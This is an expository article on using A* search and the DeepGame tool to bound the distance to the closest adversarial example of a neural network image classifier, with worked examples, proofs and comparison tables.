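# A* search for the closest adversarial example of a neural network

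## The closest adversarial example and how A* search works

A* (read "A star") is an algorithm, published in 1968, that finds the shortest path through a graph. Since 2018, several research groups have used it to find the smallest change to a given input that makes a neural network return a different label. A* is appealing partly because even an unfinished run is useful. The algorithm maintains a lower bound on the size of the change needed, which is meant to guarantee that any smaller change leaves the label the same.

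A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Its input is a list of numbers. For a grey image, the list has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. An adversarial example is an input near a given one that the classifier labels differently. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows a road sign that a network labels "go right or straight", and a slightly changed image of the same sign that it labels "go left or straight".

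### Distance and the maximum safe radius

Researchers mostly use four measures of how near two inputs are, all computed from the differences between their corresponding entries. L0 counts the entries that differ (researchers treat it as a norm, though strictly it isn't one). L1 is the sum of the absolute differences. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L∞ is the largest absolute difference.

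A claim that a network is safe "up to 0.5" is meaningless unless it specifies the norm, because different norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Brightening every pixel of a grey 28 by 28 image by 0.1 is a change of size 784 in L0, 78.4 in L1, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. Turning a single black pixel white has size 1 in all four. The uniform brightening is therefore a tenth the size of the single-pixel change in L∞, but about 78 times its size in L1.

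The maximum safe radius of an input is the distance to its closest adversarial example. Every input within that distance keeps the same label. Wu and colleagues define the radius for one wrong label at a time, and the general version is the smallest of these values. It is also called pointwise robustness, minimum adversarial distortion or minimal adversarial cost. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) describes it as the distance to the decision boundary, where two labels tie for the highest score.

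### Attacks, exact verifiers and bounded verifiers

An attack can use any method to search for an adversarial example, such as following the gradient of the scores. If it finds one at distance 2.1, the maximum safe radius is at most 2.1. This upper bound may be loose, since a much closer adversarial example may lie in a direction the attack didn't search. If the attack finds nothing, adversarial examples may still exist at any distance.

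A verifier supplies the lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists within some distance r, so the maximum safe radius is at least r. Most current tools take the distance as given. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly competition for such tools, in which each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is that a digit classifier keeps its label for every input within ε of one image. The tool can report that the property holds, report a violation with a counterexample, or end without an answer. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero.

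When tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that reports a violation, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so a proof that no counterexample exists within ε and a counterexample slightly outside ε could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the submitted input to meet its constraints exactly.

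A tool that answers such questions can also find the maximum safe radius by binary search. Each answer halves the interval that contains the radius, so ten answers shrink it about a thousandfold. But Jordan and colleagues point out that the standard technique cannot reuse its work from one distance at another.

Given enough time, an exact (or "complete") verifier always determines whether an adversarial example exists, or finds the closest one. A bounded (or "incomplete") verifier gives a guaranteed lower bound that may be far below the true value. Suppose the maximum safe radius is 0.10 and a bounded verifier certifies 0.03. The certificate is correct, but at 0.05 the verifier can't determine whether an adversarial example exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists three foundations for exact verifiers: logical constraint solvers, mixed integer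 programming, and branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards those it can resolve with quickly computed bounds.

For networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x), deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given L∞ distance is NP-complete. This follows from a theorem in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024). Unless P = NP, any exact method therefore needs more than polynomial time on some networks. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found that a closely related problem is hard even with one hidden layer, and repaired gaps in the original 2017 proof for that problem. Approximation can also be hard. For L1 distance, according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of roughly ln n of the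 true distance to the closest adversarial example for a network of n neurons, unless P = NP.

### The A* algorithm

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, set out A* for finding a minimum-cost path through a graph of states, from a start state to one of one or more goal states. Each step between states has a cost. Their running example is a road map, with cities as states and roads as steps. In a search for adversarial examples, the states are inputs and the start is the original input. A step changes one entry by a fixed amount, the step size τ, and a goal is any input that the classifier labels differently from the original. Wu and colleagues' tool DeepGame searches over the pixels of an image in roughly this way.

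For each state n that it has generated, A* keeps three numbers. The cost so far, g(n), is the lowest cost of any path found from the start to n. The estimate, h(n), is a guess at the remaining cost from n to the nearest goal. The total, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), is a guess at the cost of the best path through n. The frontier is the set of states that A* has generated but not yet expanded. The algorithm runs as follows.

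1. Put the start in the frontier with cost so far 0.
2. Remove the state with the smallest total from the frontier.
3. If that state is a goal, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise expand it: generate every state one step away, compute the cost of reaching each one by this path, and add the new ones to the frontier. If a state already has a cost so far, keep the smaller of the two. If a state that the search had already expanded gets a smaller cost, put it back in the frontier. Return to step 2.

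The search stops when it removes a goal from the frontier, which may be well after it first generates one. A goal can enter the frontier early, by a path with a large total, and it stays there as long as some other state has a smaller total.

A* is guaranteed to find the shortest route if its estimate of the remaining distance is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true distance. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the goal is admissible because no road can be shorter. If a city lies x kilometres east and y kilometres north of the goal, this distance is √(x² + y²). Hart and colleagues also consider x + y, which is too large whenever a fairly direct diagonal road exists. They note that this estimate takes less arithmetic and will usually still lead to the shortest route, but it no longer guarantees it.

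A stronger property is consistency, which requires that h(m) ≤ c(m, n) + h(n) for every step from m to n with cost c(m, n). Adding up this inequality along a path to a goal shows that a consistent estimate that is zero at goals is also admissible. An admissible estimate may not be consistent, however. In an example from the 1968 paper, the estimate is 8 at one city and 1 at a neighbour only 6 units away. Reaching the goal through that neighbour would seem to cost 7, although the first estimate already rules out any cost below 8. With a consistent estimate, A* has always found the cheapest path to a state by the time it expands that state, so the clause in step 4 about putting states back never applies.

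Setting the estimate to zero everywhere gives uniform-cost search, which expands states in order of cost so far. A zero estimate is admissible and consistent but gives no information about where the goals are. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treats uniform-cost search and A* as the same best-first procedure with different scoring rules, and uses it to find adversarial examples.

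A higher admissible estimate generally means fewer expansions. Hart and colleagues proved that, with a consistent estimate and apart from ties, A* expands only states that any other algorithm with the same guarantee and the same information must also expand. In *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"* they dropped the consistency condition from this theorem, but work published in 1985 showed that the theorem fails without it. The theorem covers the number of expansions, not the time spent computing the estimate. The 1968 paper already suggests that a weaker estimate may be preferable if it takes less time to compute.

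### Why the first goal removed is the cheapest

The proof assumes that the cost of a path is the sum of its non-negative step costs, and that the estimate is admissible and equals zero at every goal.

Let C be the cost of the cheapest goal, and fix one cheapest path from the start to it. At every moment before A* stops, some state on this path is in the frontier with its true cheapest cost so far. At the outset that state is the start, with cost 0. Later on, take the state farthest along the path that A* has expanded at its true cheapest cost. Expanding it gave the next state on the path its own true cheapest cost, because any opening stretch of a cheapest path is itself a cheapest path. A* cannot have expanded this next state at that cost, or it would be the farthest one. It is therefore waiting in the frontier. (If A* had expanded it earlier at a higher cost, step 4 put it back.)

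Call this waiting state n. Its cost so far is exact and its estimate does not overshoot, so

f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + (true remaining cost from n) = C.

The smallest total in the frontier is at most f(n), and so at most C. When A* removes its first goal, that goal has the smallest total in the frontier. Its estimate is zero, so its total equals its cost, which is therefore at most C. No goal costs less than C, so the first goal that A* removes is a cheapest goal.

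The argument also gives a lower bound throughout the search, because the smallest total in the frontier is at most C even before the search finishes. Hansen and Zhou (2011), in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, pair this bound with an upper bound, the cost of the best goal found so far, and the two converge on the optimum. The smallest total never falls if the estimate is consistent, but it can if the estimate is only admissible. The highest value seen so far is then still a valid lower bound, because every earlier value was one.

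If a run is stopped when the smallest total is 1.7, no adversarial example in the graph is closer than 1.7 to the original input. The graph contains only inputs that the steps can reach, so this bound doesn't cover inputs between grid points. Extending it to them takes a further argument, usually based on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change as the input changes.

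The assumption about sums also depends on the norm. Under L1, path cost equals distance when each step changes one entry by τ and no step undoes another. Under L2, path cost can exceed distance. For example, suppose the start is (0, 0) and the only goal is (1, 1). Going through (1, 0) takes two steps of length 1, so the path cost is 2, while the straight-line distance is 1.41. If a search used the straight-line distance from the start as its cost so far, then at (1, 0) it would add the correct remaining distance of 1 and get a total of 2. This total exceeds the distance from the start to the goal, even though the estimate of the remaining distance is admissible.

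A* always stops on a finite graph, such as a grid of fixed step size over inputs between 0 and 1. For infinite graphs, Hart and colleagues require every step to cost at least some fixed amount δ > 0. _Formal Properties of A*_ (Stein, Lettmann and Hagen, 2021) shows that without this requirement, A* can follow an endless path forever while a goal remains in the frontier, because steps that cost 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to 1. The paper also gives a graph with infinitely many goals, each with a lower cost than the one before, so no lowest-cost goal exists.

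### A graph worked by hand

A small example has six states: the start S, three intermediate states A, B and C, and two goals, G1 and G2. The steps are S to A (length 2), S to B (3), A to G1 (6), A to C (6), B to C (2) and C to G2 (2). The shortest path to G1 has length 8. The shortest path to G2 goes through B and C and has length 7, so G2 is the right answer.

Let the estimates be 4 at S, 3 at A, 3 at B, 1 at C and 0 at both goals. The true remaining costs are 7 at S, 6 at A, 4 at B and 2 at C, so the estimates are admissible. They are also consistent across all six steps.

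| State removed | Frontier afterwards (cost so far + estimate = total) | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | S: 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 |
| S | A: 2 + 3 = 5; B: 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 |
| A | B: 3 + 3 = 6; G1: 8 + 0 = 8; C: 8 + 1 = 9 | 6 |
| B | C: 5 + 1 = 6; G1: 8 + 0 = 8 | 6 |
| C | G2: 7 + 0 = 7; G1: 8 + 0 = 8 | 7 |
| G2 | search stops, cost 7 | |

G1 enters the frontier on the second expansion. A search that stopped as soon as it found a goal would have returned G1, at cost 8. A* keeps G1 in the frontier, finds a cheaper path to C through B, and reaches G2. The last column shows the lower bound, which rises from 4 to the true value of 7. Uniform-cost search expands the same four states, but its bound starts at 0 and then rises to 2, 3, 5, and 7. With a perfect estimate, A* would not expand A.

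Suppose the estimate at B is 6, above the true remaining cost of 4, and everything else is unchanged. After A* expands S, the frontier holds A with total 5 and B with total 3 + 6 = 9. A* expands A next, which adds G1 with total 8 and C with total 9. G1 now has the smallest total, so A* removes it and stops. It returns a goal of cost 8 without ever expanding B, which leads to the goal of cost 7. The lower bound of 8 is also wrong. If these states were images, someone relying on it would assume that every change smaller than 8 is harmless.

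With a smaller error in the estimate, A* can still return the right answer but give a wrong lower bound if it is stopped early. If the estimate at B is 4.5, A* again expands S and A, and the frontier then holds B at 7.5, G1 at 8 and C at 9. It expands B next and later returns G2 at cost 7, which is correct. But a run interrupted just before expanding B would have reported 7.5 as a lower bound on the minimum cost, which is 7. For anyone who wants a certificate from an unfinished search, finding the right goal on test cases is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is admissible.

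### Weighted A*

Weighted A* orders the frontier by g(n) + w × h(n), where h is admissible and the weight w is greater than 1, so it can deliberately overestimate the remaining distance to a goal. States that seem close to a goal move forward in the queue, and the search usually reaches a goal sooner. The path it returns is at most w times as long as the shortest path to any goal.

_Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality_ (Holte, Majadas and colleagues, 2019) gives the proof line by line, and it differs only slightly from the proof for A*. Just before the search removes a goal, the frontier contains a state n on the cheapest path, and g(n) is the true cheapest cost of reaching n. The weighted total of n is at most g(n) + w × (true remaining cost), which is at most w × C, where C is the cost of the cheapest path. The goal that the search removes has a weighted total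 no larger than n's, and a goal's weighted total equals its cost, so that cost is at most w × C.

The same reasoning applies to an estimate that overshoots by accident, as long as its error has a known limit. If h never exceeds w times the true remaining cost, A* returns a goal with cost at most w × C, and the smallest total divided by w is a valid lower bound. In the spoiled example, the estimate of 6 at B is 1.5 times the true value, so the smallest total of 8 gives a lower bound of 8 / 1.5, about 5.3, which is below 7.

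With w = 2 and the original estimates, the six-state graph gives A a weighted total of 8 and B one of 9. The search expands A, removes G1 and returns a cost of 8, although the guarantee allowed anything up to 14. Returned costs are often well below the guaranteed limit, though Holte and colleagues' evidence for this comes from problems that don't involve neural networks. In one of their examples, a weight of 10 yields a path of cost 22 when the best path costs 20. Across 568 planning problems and weights from 1.2 to 16, they found that the median solution was optimal with five of the six estimates they tried. On sliding-tile puzzles, pancake sorting and vehicle routing, the median was above the optimum at weights of 2 and higher.

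A weighted search can still produce a lower bound on the optimum, because the unweighted totals remain available. In the run with w = 2, B is still in the frontier when the search stops, and its unweighted total of 3 + 3 = 6 is the smallest there. The optimum therefore lies between 6 and 8, a narrower range than the factor of 2 gives. Hansen and Zhou build on this by letting the search continue after it finds its first goal. The search discards every state whose unweighted total is at least as large as that of the best goal found so far, and when no states are left, that goal is optimal. In the six-state graph, the search expands two more states, B and C, and reaches G2.

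## DeepGame: A* over small changes to pixels

DeepGame is a tool that approaches the maximum safe radius of an image from both sides. A* gives a lower bound, and a randomised search gives an upper bound by finding adversarial examples. Wu and colleagues released the DeepGame paper in 2018 and published the final version in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2020.

DeepGame builds on two earlier tools, DLV and SafeCV, from overlapping groups of researchers. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced DLV, which reduces the neighbourhood of an image to finitely many points, searches them exhaustively, and uses the constraint solver Z3 to extend the analysis to deeper layers of the network. Its guarantee assumes that every step is "minimal", meaning that no change of label between the two ends of the step can go undetected. According to *A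 Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the later tools ensure this with a Lipschitz constant. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced SafeCV, which treats the search as a two-player game and explores it by random sampling, without using the network's internals. DeepGame keeps the finite set of points and the game, and adds A* to get a lower bound.

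### The grid of images

DeepGame considers only images on a grid around the original, where every entry differs from its original value by a whole multiple of the step size τ. If τ is 0.1 and a pixel has the value 0.35, its possible values on the grid are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. Each move adds τ to one entry or subtracts τ from it. If that would take the entry below 0 or above 1, DeepGame uses 0 or 1 instead. A colour pixel has separate entries for red, green and blue, and DeepGame can change each one on its own.

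The grid makes the problem finite but still large. With 11 possible values per entry, a three-pixel grey image has 1,331 grid images. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels and therefore more than 10^816 grid images. Wu and colleagues prove that solving the game exactly takes time polynomial in d/τ, where d is the largest distance searched, but exponential in the number of entries. They conclude that working with the whole game explicitly is impractical.

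The grid radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example on the grid. It is at least as large as the maximum safe radius, because every grid image is also an ordinary image, and it can be larger because a closer adversarial example may lie between grid points. Wu and colleagues can bound the difference between the two if τ is small enough relative to the network's margins and Lipschitz constants.

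### The cooperative game

DeepGame first divides the entries of the image into separate groups called features. It can do this by measuring how sensitive the network's output is to each entry and grouping entries with similar influence. It can also use SIFT, a standard image-processing method that finds distinctive spots without using the network.

The first player chooses a feature. The second player chooses an entry within it and whether to raise or lower that entry by τ. They repeat this until the network gives the image the wrong label they are looking for, or until the image's distance from the original exceeds d. The score is the final distance from the original, and in the cooperative version both players try to minimize it.

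If there is an adversarial grid image within d, the score under perfect play equals the grid radius. The players can reach every grid image through some sequence of moves, so the best they can do is reach the closest adversarial one. The division into features therefore doesn't affect the answer. Since both players have the same aim, they can be treated as one player choosing among all entries, which makes the game a shortest-path problem of the kind A* solves.

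In a second version of the game, the players compete. The first looks for the feature that is hardest to exploit, to make the final distance as large as possible, while the second looks for the smallest damaging change within that feature. For the lower bound in this version, DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, a method from chess programs that skips moves that can't affect the result. On a picture of a ship divided into ten features, Wu and colleagues found after three iterations that at least one feature was robust at an L2 distance of 0.48, and that all ten were vulnerable beyond 1.75. In three of the features, changing a single entry changed the label.

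### The A* procedure

For the cooperative game, the search runs as follows.

1. Make the original image the current image.
2. Go through every feature of the current image, and through every entry in each feature.
3. For each entry, create one image with the entry raised by τ and one with it lowered by τ.
4. For each new image, add its distance from the original to an estimate of the remaining distance to an adversarial example. Store this total.
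5. Among all stored images that the search has not yet expanded, make the one with the smallest total the current image.
6. If the current image is adversarial, stop and return its distance from the original. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 are the expansion. They loop over all features and all entries to generate every available move, so neither player makes a choice here. Selection happens in step 5.

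The estimate in step 4 is the current margin divided by the sum of two Lipschitz constants, one for the score of the current label and one for the score of a rival label. With several rival labels, DeepGame uses the largest sum. An image with a wide margin needs a large change before its label can flip, so it gets a high estimate and stays in the frontier longer.

DeepGame can stop at an adversarial example or at a chosen depth, which is the number of moves from the original. Once the search has explored all images up to that depth without finding an adversarial example, it reports the distance of that level as its lower bound, then allows one more move and continues. Wu and colleagues justify this by treating all images at the same depth as equally far from the original. Under L1 this is true as long as no move undoes another and no entry hits 0 or 1. Under L2 it is false, because two moves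 on the same entry give a distance of 2τ, while two moves on different entries give about 1.41τ.

Unlike the A* of 1968, the pseudocode also has no step that checks whether the search has already generated an image. Raising pixel 1 and then pixel 2 gives the same image as raising them in the other order, but the search tree contains both. Ten moves on ten different entries can be made in about 3.6 million orders. A program can avoid this duplication by keeping a record of the images it has generated, but this uses more memory.

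### Three expansions on a three-pixel image

As an example, a grey image has pixel values 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the classifier has two labels, the step size is 0.1 and distances are in L1. The margin of the original image is 0.55. Raising pixel 1 by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.3, raising pixel 2 lowers it by 0.2, and raising pixel 3 lowers it by 0.1. Lowering a pixel has the opposite effect. The two Lipschitz constants are assumed to add up to 5. The margin can fall by at most 3 per unit of distance, so the constants are valid but loose, and the estimate is admissible.

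The original has an estimate of 0.55 / 5 = 0.11. Expanding it gives six images.

| Move from the original | Margin | Distance + estimate = total |
|---|---|---|
| raise pixel 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| raise pixel 2 | 0.35 | 0.1 + 0.07 = 0.17 |
| raise pixel 3 | 0.45 | 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 |
| lower pixel 3 | 0.65 | 0.1 + 0.13 = 0.23 |
| lower pixel 2 | 0.75 | 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| lower pixel 1 | 0.85 | 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.27 |

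None of the six images is adversarial. The search next expands the image with pixel 1 raised, and one of the new images has pixel 1 raised again. Its margin is −0.05, so the other label now has the higher score. It is an adversarial example at distance 0.2, and its total is also 0.2. But two images with lower totals, 0.17 and 0.19, are still in the queue, so the search can't stop yet.

The third expansion starts from the image with pixel 2 raised. The best image it produces has pixels 1 and 2 raised, with a margin of 0.05 and a total of 0.21. The second expansion had already produced the same image by raising the pixels in the other order. A fourth expansion, from the image with pixel 3 raised, produces no image with a total below 0.23. The adversarial example now has the smallest total, and the search stops with a grid radius of 0.2.

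The smallest total in the frontier started at 0.11, then rose to 0.15, 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20. Each of these is a valid lower bound on the grid radius. The rule based on depth gives a coarser bound of 0.1 after the search has checked the six images one move away. However, raising pixel 1 by just over 0.183, which falls between grid points, changes the label. The bounds of 0.19 and 0.20 are therefore correct for the grid but too high for the maximum safe radius.

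### Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound

DeepGame uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games, to find adversarial examples quickly. The search builds part of the game tree and evaluates the branches by playing random games from them. Each iteration has four stages.

In the selection stage, the search walks down from the original image to the edge of the tree built so far. At each branching it draws the next child at random, with a probability proportional to the weight

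d × n′ / r′ + √(2 ln n / n′),

where n is the number of visits to the parent, n′ the number of visits to the child, and r′ the sum of the distances found in games through that child. The first term is d divided by the child's average distance, so it favours branches that have led to close adversarial examples. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose d is 10 and the search has visited the parent five times. One child has four visits and an average distance of 5, which gives it a weight of 2.0 + 0.9 = 2.9. The other has a single visit with a distance of 8, and its weight is 1.25 + 1.79, or about 3.0. The second child is now slightly more likely to come up, despite its worse result, because one game says little about a branch.

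Next, the search takes the image it has reached and adds its children to the tree. From each child, it plays a game with random moves until the label changes or the distance exceeds d. Finally, it passes the results back up the tree, updating the totals, visit counts and the closest adversarial example found in each branch.

Any adversarial example gives a valid upper bound, whether or not the Lipschitz constants are right. The bound never gets worse as the search continues, but it is certain to reach the grid radius only when the search has expanded the whole tree. DeepGame can stop earlier, either after a set number of iterations without improvement or at a time limit. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* reports two MNIST images on which the same kind of search converged within 50 iterations to examples that changed two pixels, and confirms that these examples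 were optimal. Those are easy cases, since there are few ways to change only two pixels.

Finding an upper bound can be very fast even for large images. Wicker and colleagues tested the network that won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard camera pictures. Each picture has 37,632 entries, yet changing 4.85 of them on average was enough to change the label. The search took about 0.3 seconds per picture. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light green with 90% confidence. Wu and colleagues repeat the figure of 4.85 entries in their account of DeepGame.

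### What the search needs from the network

Both searches submit images to the network and read its scores, without needing gradients or a translation of the network into constraints. A* also needs a Lipschitz constant for each label's score, though it doesn't have to be the smallest valid one. Most common layers have such constants, including convolutional, ReLU, sigmoid and max-pooling layers, so the method isn't restricted to one type of network. But the usual ways of computing the constants require the network's weights, so a user who can only submit queries would have to get the constants from someone else.

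The size of the search depends on the number of input entries and the step size. A larger network makes each query slower and may have larger Lipschitz constants, but it doesn't add images to the grid. This made the method attractive in 2018. Wu and colleagues cite a constraint solver that could handle networks with about 300 ReLU units. Huang's slides on DeepGame, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, show results for an image network with 138 million parameters.

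A user can also stop either search at any time and keep its current bound, whereas an exact solver that runs out of time may return nothing. If the Lipschitz constants are valid and the search handles distances correctly, DeepGame's two bounds always give a range for the grid radius, and more computing time can only narrow it.

### How close the two bounds came

The main demonstration uses an MNIST image of a 4. After a few iterations, the upper bound was 2.84 in L2 and the lower bound was 0.012, so the upper bound was about 237 times the lower one.

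A distance of 2.84 is roughly enough to turn eight black pixels white. A distance of 0.012 allows one pixel to change by three grey levels out of 255, or nine pixels to change by one level each. Most changes that anyone would worry about lie between these two distances, where the search had neither found an adversarial example nor ruled one out. Wu and colleagues also plot the bounds for a "keep right" sign from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, and again the upper bound falls and the lower bound rises as the searches continue.

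Each iteration of the tree search typically took minutes. A* iterations also took minutes at first, but could take hours as the tree grew, because the number of possible images rises steeply with each move. An MNIST image has between 784 and 1,568 distinct neighbours one move away, depending on how many of its pixels are already fully black or white. There can be about 1.2 million images two moves away and about 640 million three moves away. To raise the lower bound by one level, the search has to process every image in that level except those the estimate lets it postpone, which are few when the Lipschitz constants are loose.

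Wu and colleagues also tested how the gap between the bounds depends on the number of entries the searches can change. They divided the same image of a 4 into ten features and let the searches change the pixels in two of them, then in more, up to all ten. Each time they allowed ten iterations of the tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap widened as they added features. When A* can change the whole image, 1,000 iterations are at best barely enough to expand every image one move from the original. The experiment covers only one image and one norm, but the gap widens because there are more possible moves, and their number grows in the same way for any image.

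### The comparison with attacks

The paper's largest experiment compares DeepGame with five other tools on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The tools had ten minutes, and Wu and colleagues counted only images that the network had originally classified correctly. They measured distance in L0, the number of pixels changed.

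Three of the rivals, DLV, SafeCV and L0-TRE, share authors with DeepGame. L0-TRE, from *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), computes lower and upper bounds on the safe radius in L0 and finds adversarial examples in the process. It runs many calculations in parallel on graphics processors. The CW attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, treats the search as an optimisation problem and follows gradients. The JSMA attack ranks pixels by their influence on the network's decision and changes the most influential first.

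| Tool | MNIST: mean pixels changed | MNIST: mean seconds | CIFAR-10: mean pixels changed | CIFAR-10: mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

On MNIST, DeepGame found the closest adversarial examples on average, about one pixel closer than CW's, and took a quarter of the time. Its distances also varied less from image to image, with a standard deviation of 2.48 pixels against 4.91 for CW. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE did slightly better than DeepGame and was about 20 times faster. Wu and colleagues call their tool's performance competitive, which is fair. But the averages cover only the adversarial examples each tool produced, and the table gives no success rates,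 so failing on difficult images would improve a tool's average.

The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. In its own paper, SafeCV changed an average of 14.1 entries on MNIST with a limit of one minute per image, about half its average in the DeepGame comparison. The two papers used different networks and images, and they counted some changes differently. The SafeCV paper counted changed entries for its own tool but took its CW figures from an earlier paper that counted changed pixels, and one colour pixel can contain three changed entries. Wu and colleagues avoided this mismatch by counting pixels for every tool.

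For this experiment they ran A* as an attack. They multiplied the estimate by a constant, as in weighted A*, so that the search would favour images likely to be near an adversarial example. The estimate was then no longer admissible, so the search may not have found the closest adversarial example, even on the grid. They also set τ to 1, so that each move took an entry all the way to 0 or 1. This suits L0, which counts a slight change to a pixel the same as an extreme one.

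The use of L0 is another reason the paper's guarantees don't cover the experiment. The guarantees require every possible image to be close to some grid image. A finer grid achieves this in L1, L2 or L∞, but not in L0, because an image slightly off the grid in every entry differs from every grid image in all of its entries, however small the step size. Huang's slides present the same table under a heading about finding upper bounds. The experiment does test that, but it doesn't test the lower bound from A*.

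Wu and colleagues also didn't include an exact verifier, so the table can't show how far any tool was from the true minimum. An average of 6.11 pixels is better than 7.07, but the closest adversarial examples might need six pixels on average or only three. Enumeration would have given part of the answer for some of the CIFAR-10 images. With τ set to 1, each of a pixel's three entries can stay as it is, go to 0 or go to 1, so there are at most 26 ways to change a pixel and 26,624 ways to change one pixel in the image. Trying them all would show which images have a one-pixel adversarial example on that grid, and how often each tool missed it.

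## Lipschitz constants and the estimate of remaining distance

The reliability of DeepGame's lower bound depends on its Lipschitz constants. If they are too small, the estimate of the remaining distance can exceed the true distance, and the bound can be false. If they are far too large, the bound is correct, but the estimate is almost useless for guiding A*.

### Deriving the estimate

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its values at two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most L × r. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 4.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog", and the two scores have constants 3 and 2. A change of size r can lower the cat score by at most 3r and raise the dog score by at most 2r. The margin of 1.5 therefore shrinks by at most 5r, and it can't reach zero before r = 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. In general, the label cannot change within a distance of

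margin / (constant of the current label + constant of the rival label).

Every adversarial example is at least this far away, so the estimate is admissible.

When there are several rivals, Wu and colleagues divide the smallest margin by the largest sum of constants. Suppose "frog" has a score of 0.5 and a constant of 7. The largest sum is then 3 + 7 = 10, and the estimate falls to 0.15. This is needlessly low because it combines the narrow margin over "dog" with the steep score of "frog". Dividing each margin by its own sum gives 0.3 for "dog" and 0.35 for "frog", and the smaller of these is also a valid estimate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) treats each rival separately in this way, and also replaces the sum with a single constant for the difference between the two scores. This constant is never larger than the sum, and it is much smaller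 if the scores tend to rise and fall together.

The estimate is consistent as well as admissible, since a step of length τ can change it by at most τ. However, the formula uses the margin of the image's current label, so its value is positive even at an adversarial example. A program has to set the estimate to zero there, as the proof for A* requires.

### Tight, loose and invalid constants

In the three-pixel example from the account of DeepGame, the margin of 0.55 falls by at most 3 per unit of L1 distance. The smallest valid sum of the constants is therefore 3, and the example used 5. The table shows the same search with four different sums, assuming that the program discards images it has already generated.

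| Sum of constants | Estimate at the original | Smallest total after one expansion | Expansions before stopping | Distance returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (invalid) | 0.275 | 0.225 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 (tight) | 0.183 | 0.183 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.110 | 0.150 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 500 (loose) | 0.001 | 0.101 | 7 | 0.2 |

All four searches return the right adversarial example. With the invalid sum, however, a run stopped early would report a lower bound of 0.275 or 0.225, both above the grid radius of 0.2. With the tight sum, the estimate at the original input equals the maximum safe radius before the search expands any nodes.

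With a sum of 500, the search has to expand the original and all six of its neighbours because every estimate is much smaller than one step. In L1, an image k moves from the original normally has distance kτ, so if all estimates are below τ, its total lies between kτ and (k + 1)τ. A* then expands every image at one depth before any image at the next, as uniform-cost search does. The estimate affects only the order within a depth, which matters only at the depth where the search finds its first adversarial example.

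### Raw scores and softmax probabilities

Wu and colleagues compute their margins from probabilities. Most classifiers convert raw scores (logits) into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. This conversion doesn't change the label, but it can change the estimate of remaining distance a great deal.

If the raw margin between two labels can fall by at most 20 per unit of distance, then at a raw margin of 10 the estimate from raw scores is 10 / 20 = 0.5. The probabilities there are about 0.99995 and 0.00005, so their margin is just under 1. Softmax is steepest where the labels tie, and there the margin between probabilities can fall by 10 per unit of distance. The estimate from probabilities is therefore about 1 / 10 = 0.1, a fifth of the estimate from raw scores. The two estimates are nearly equal close to a tie.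 At a raw margin of 0.5, the estimate is 0.025 from raw scores and 0.0245 from probabilities.

A margin between probabilities is at most 1, so the estimate is at most 1 divided by the sum of the constants. If the step size is 0.1, the estimate can exceed one step only if that sum is below 10.

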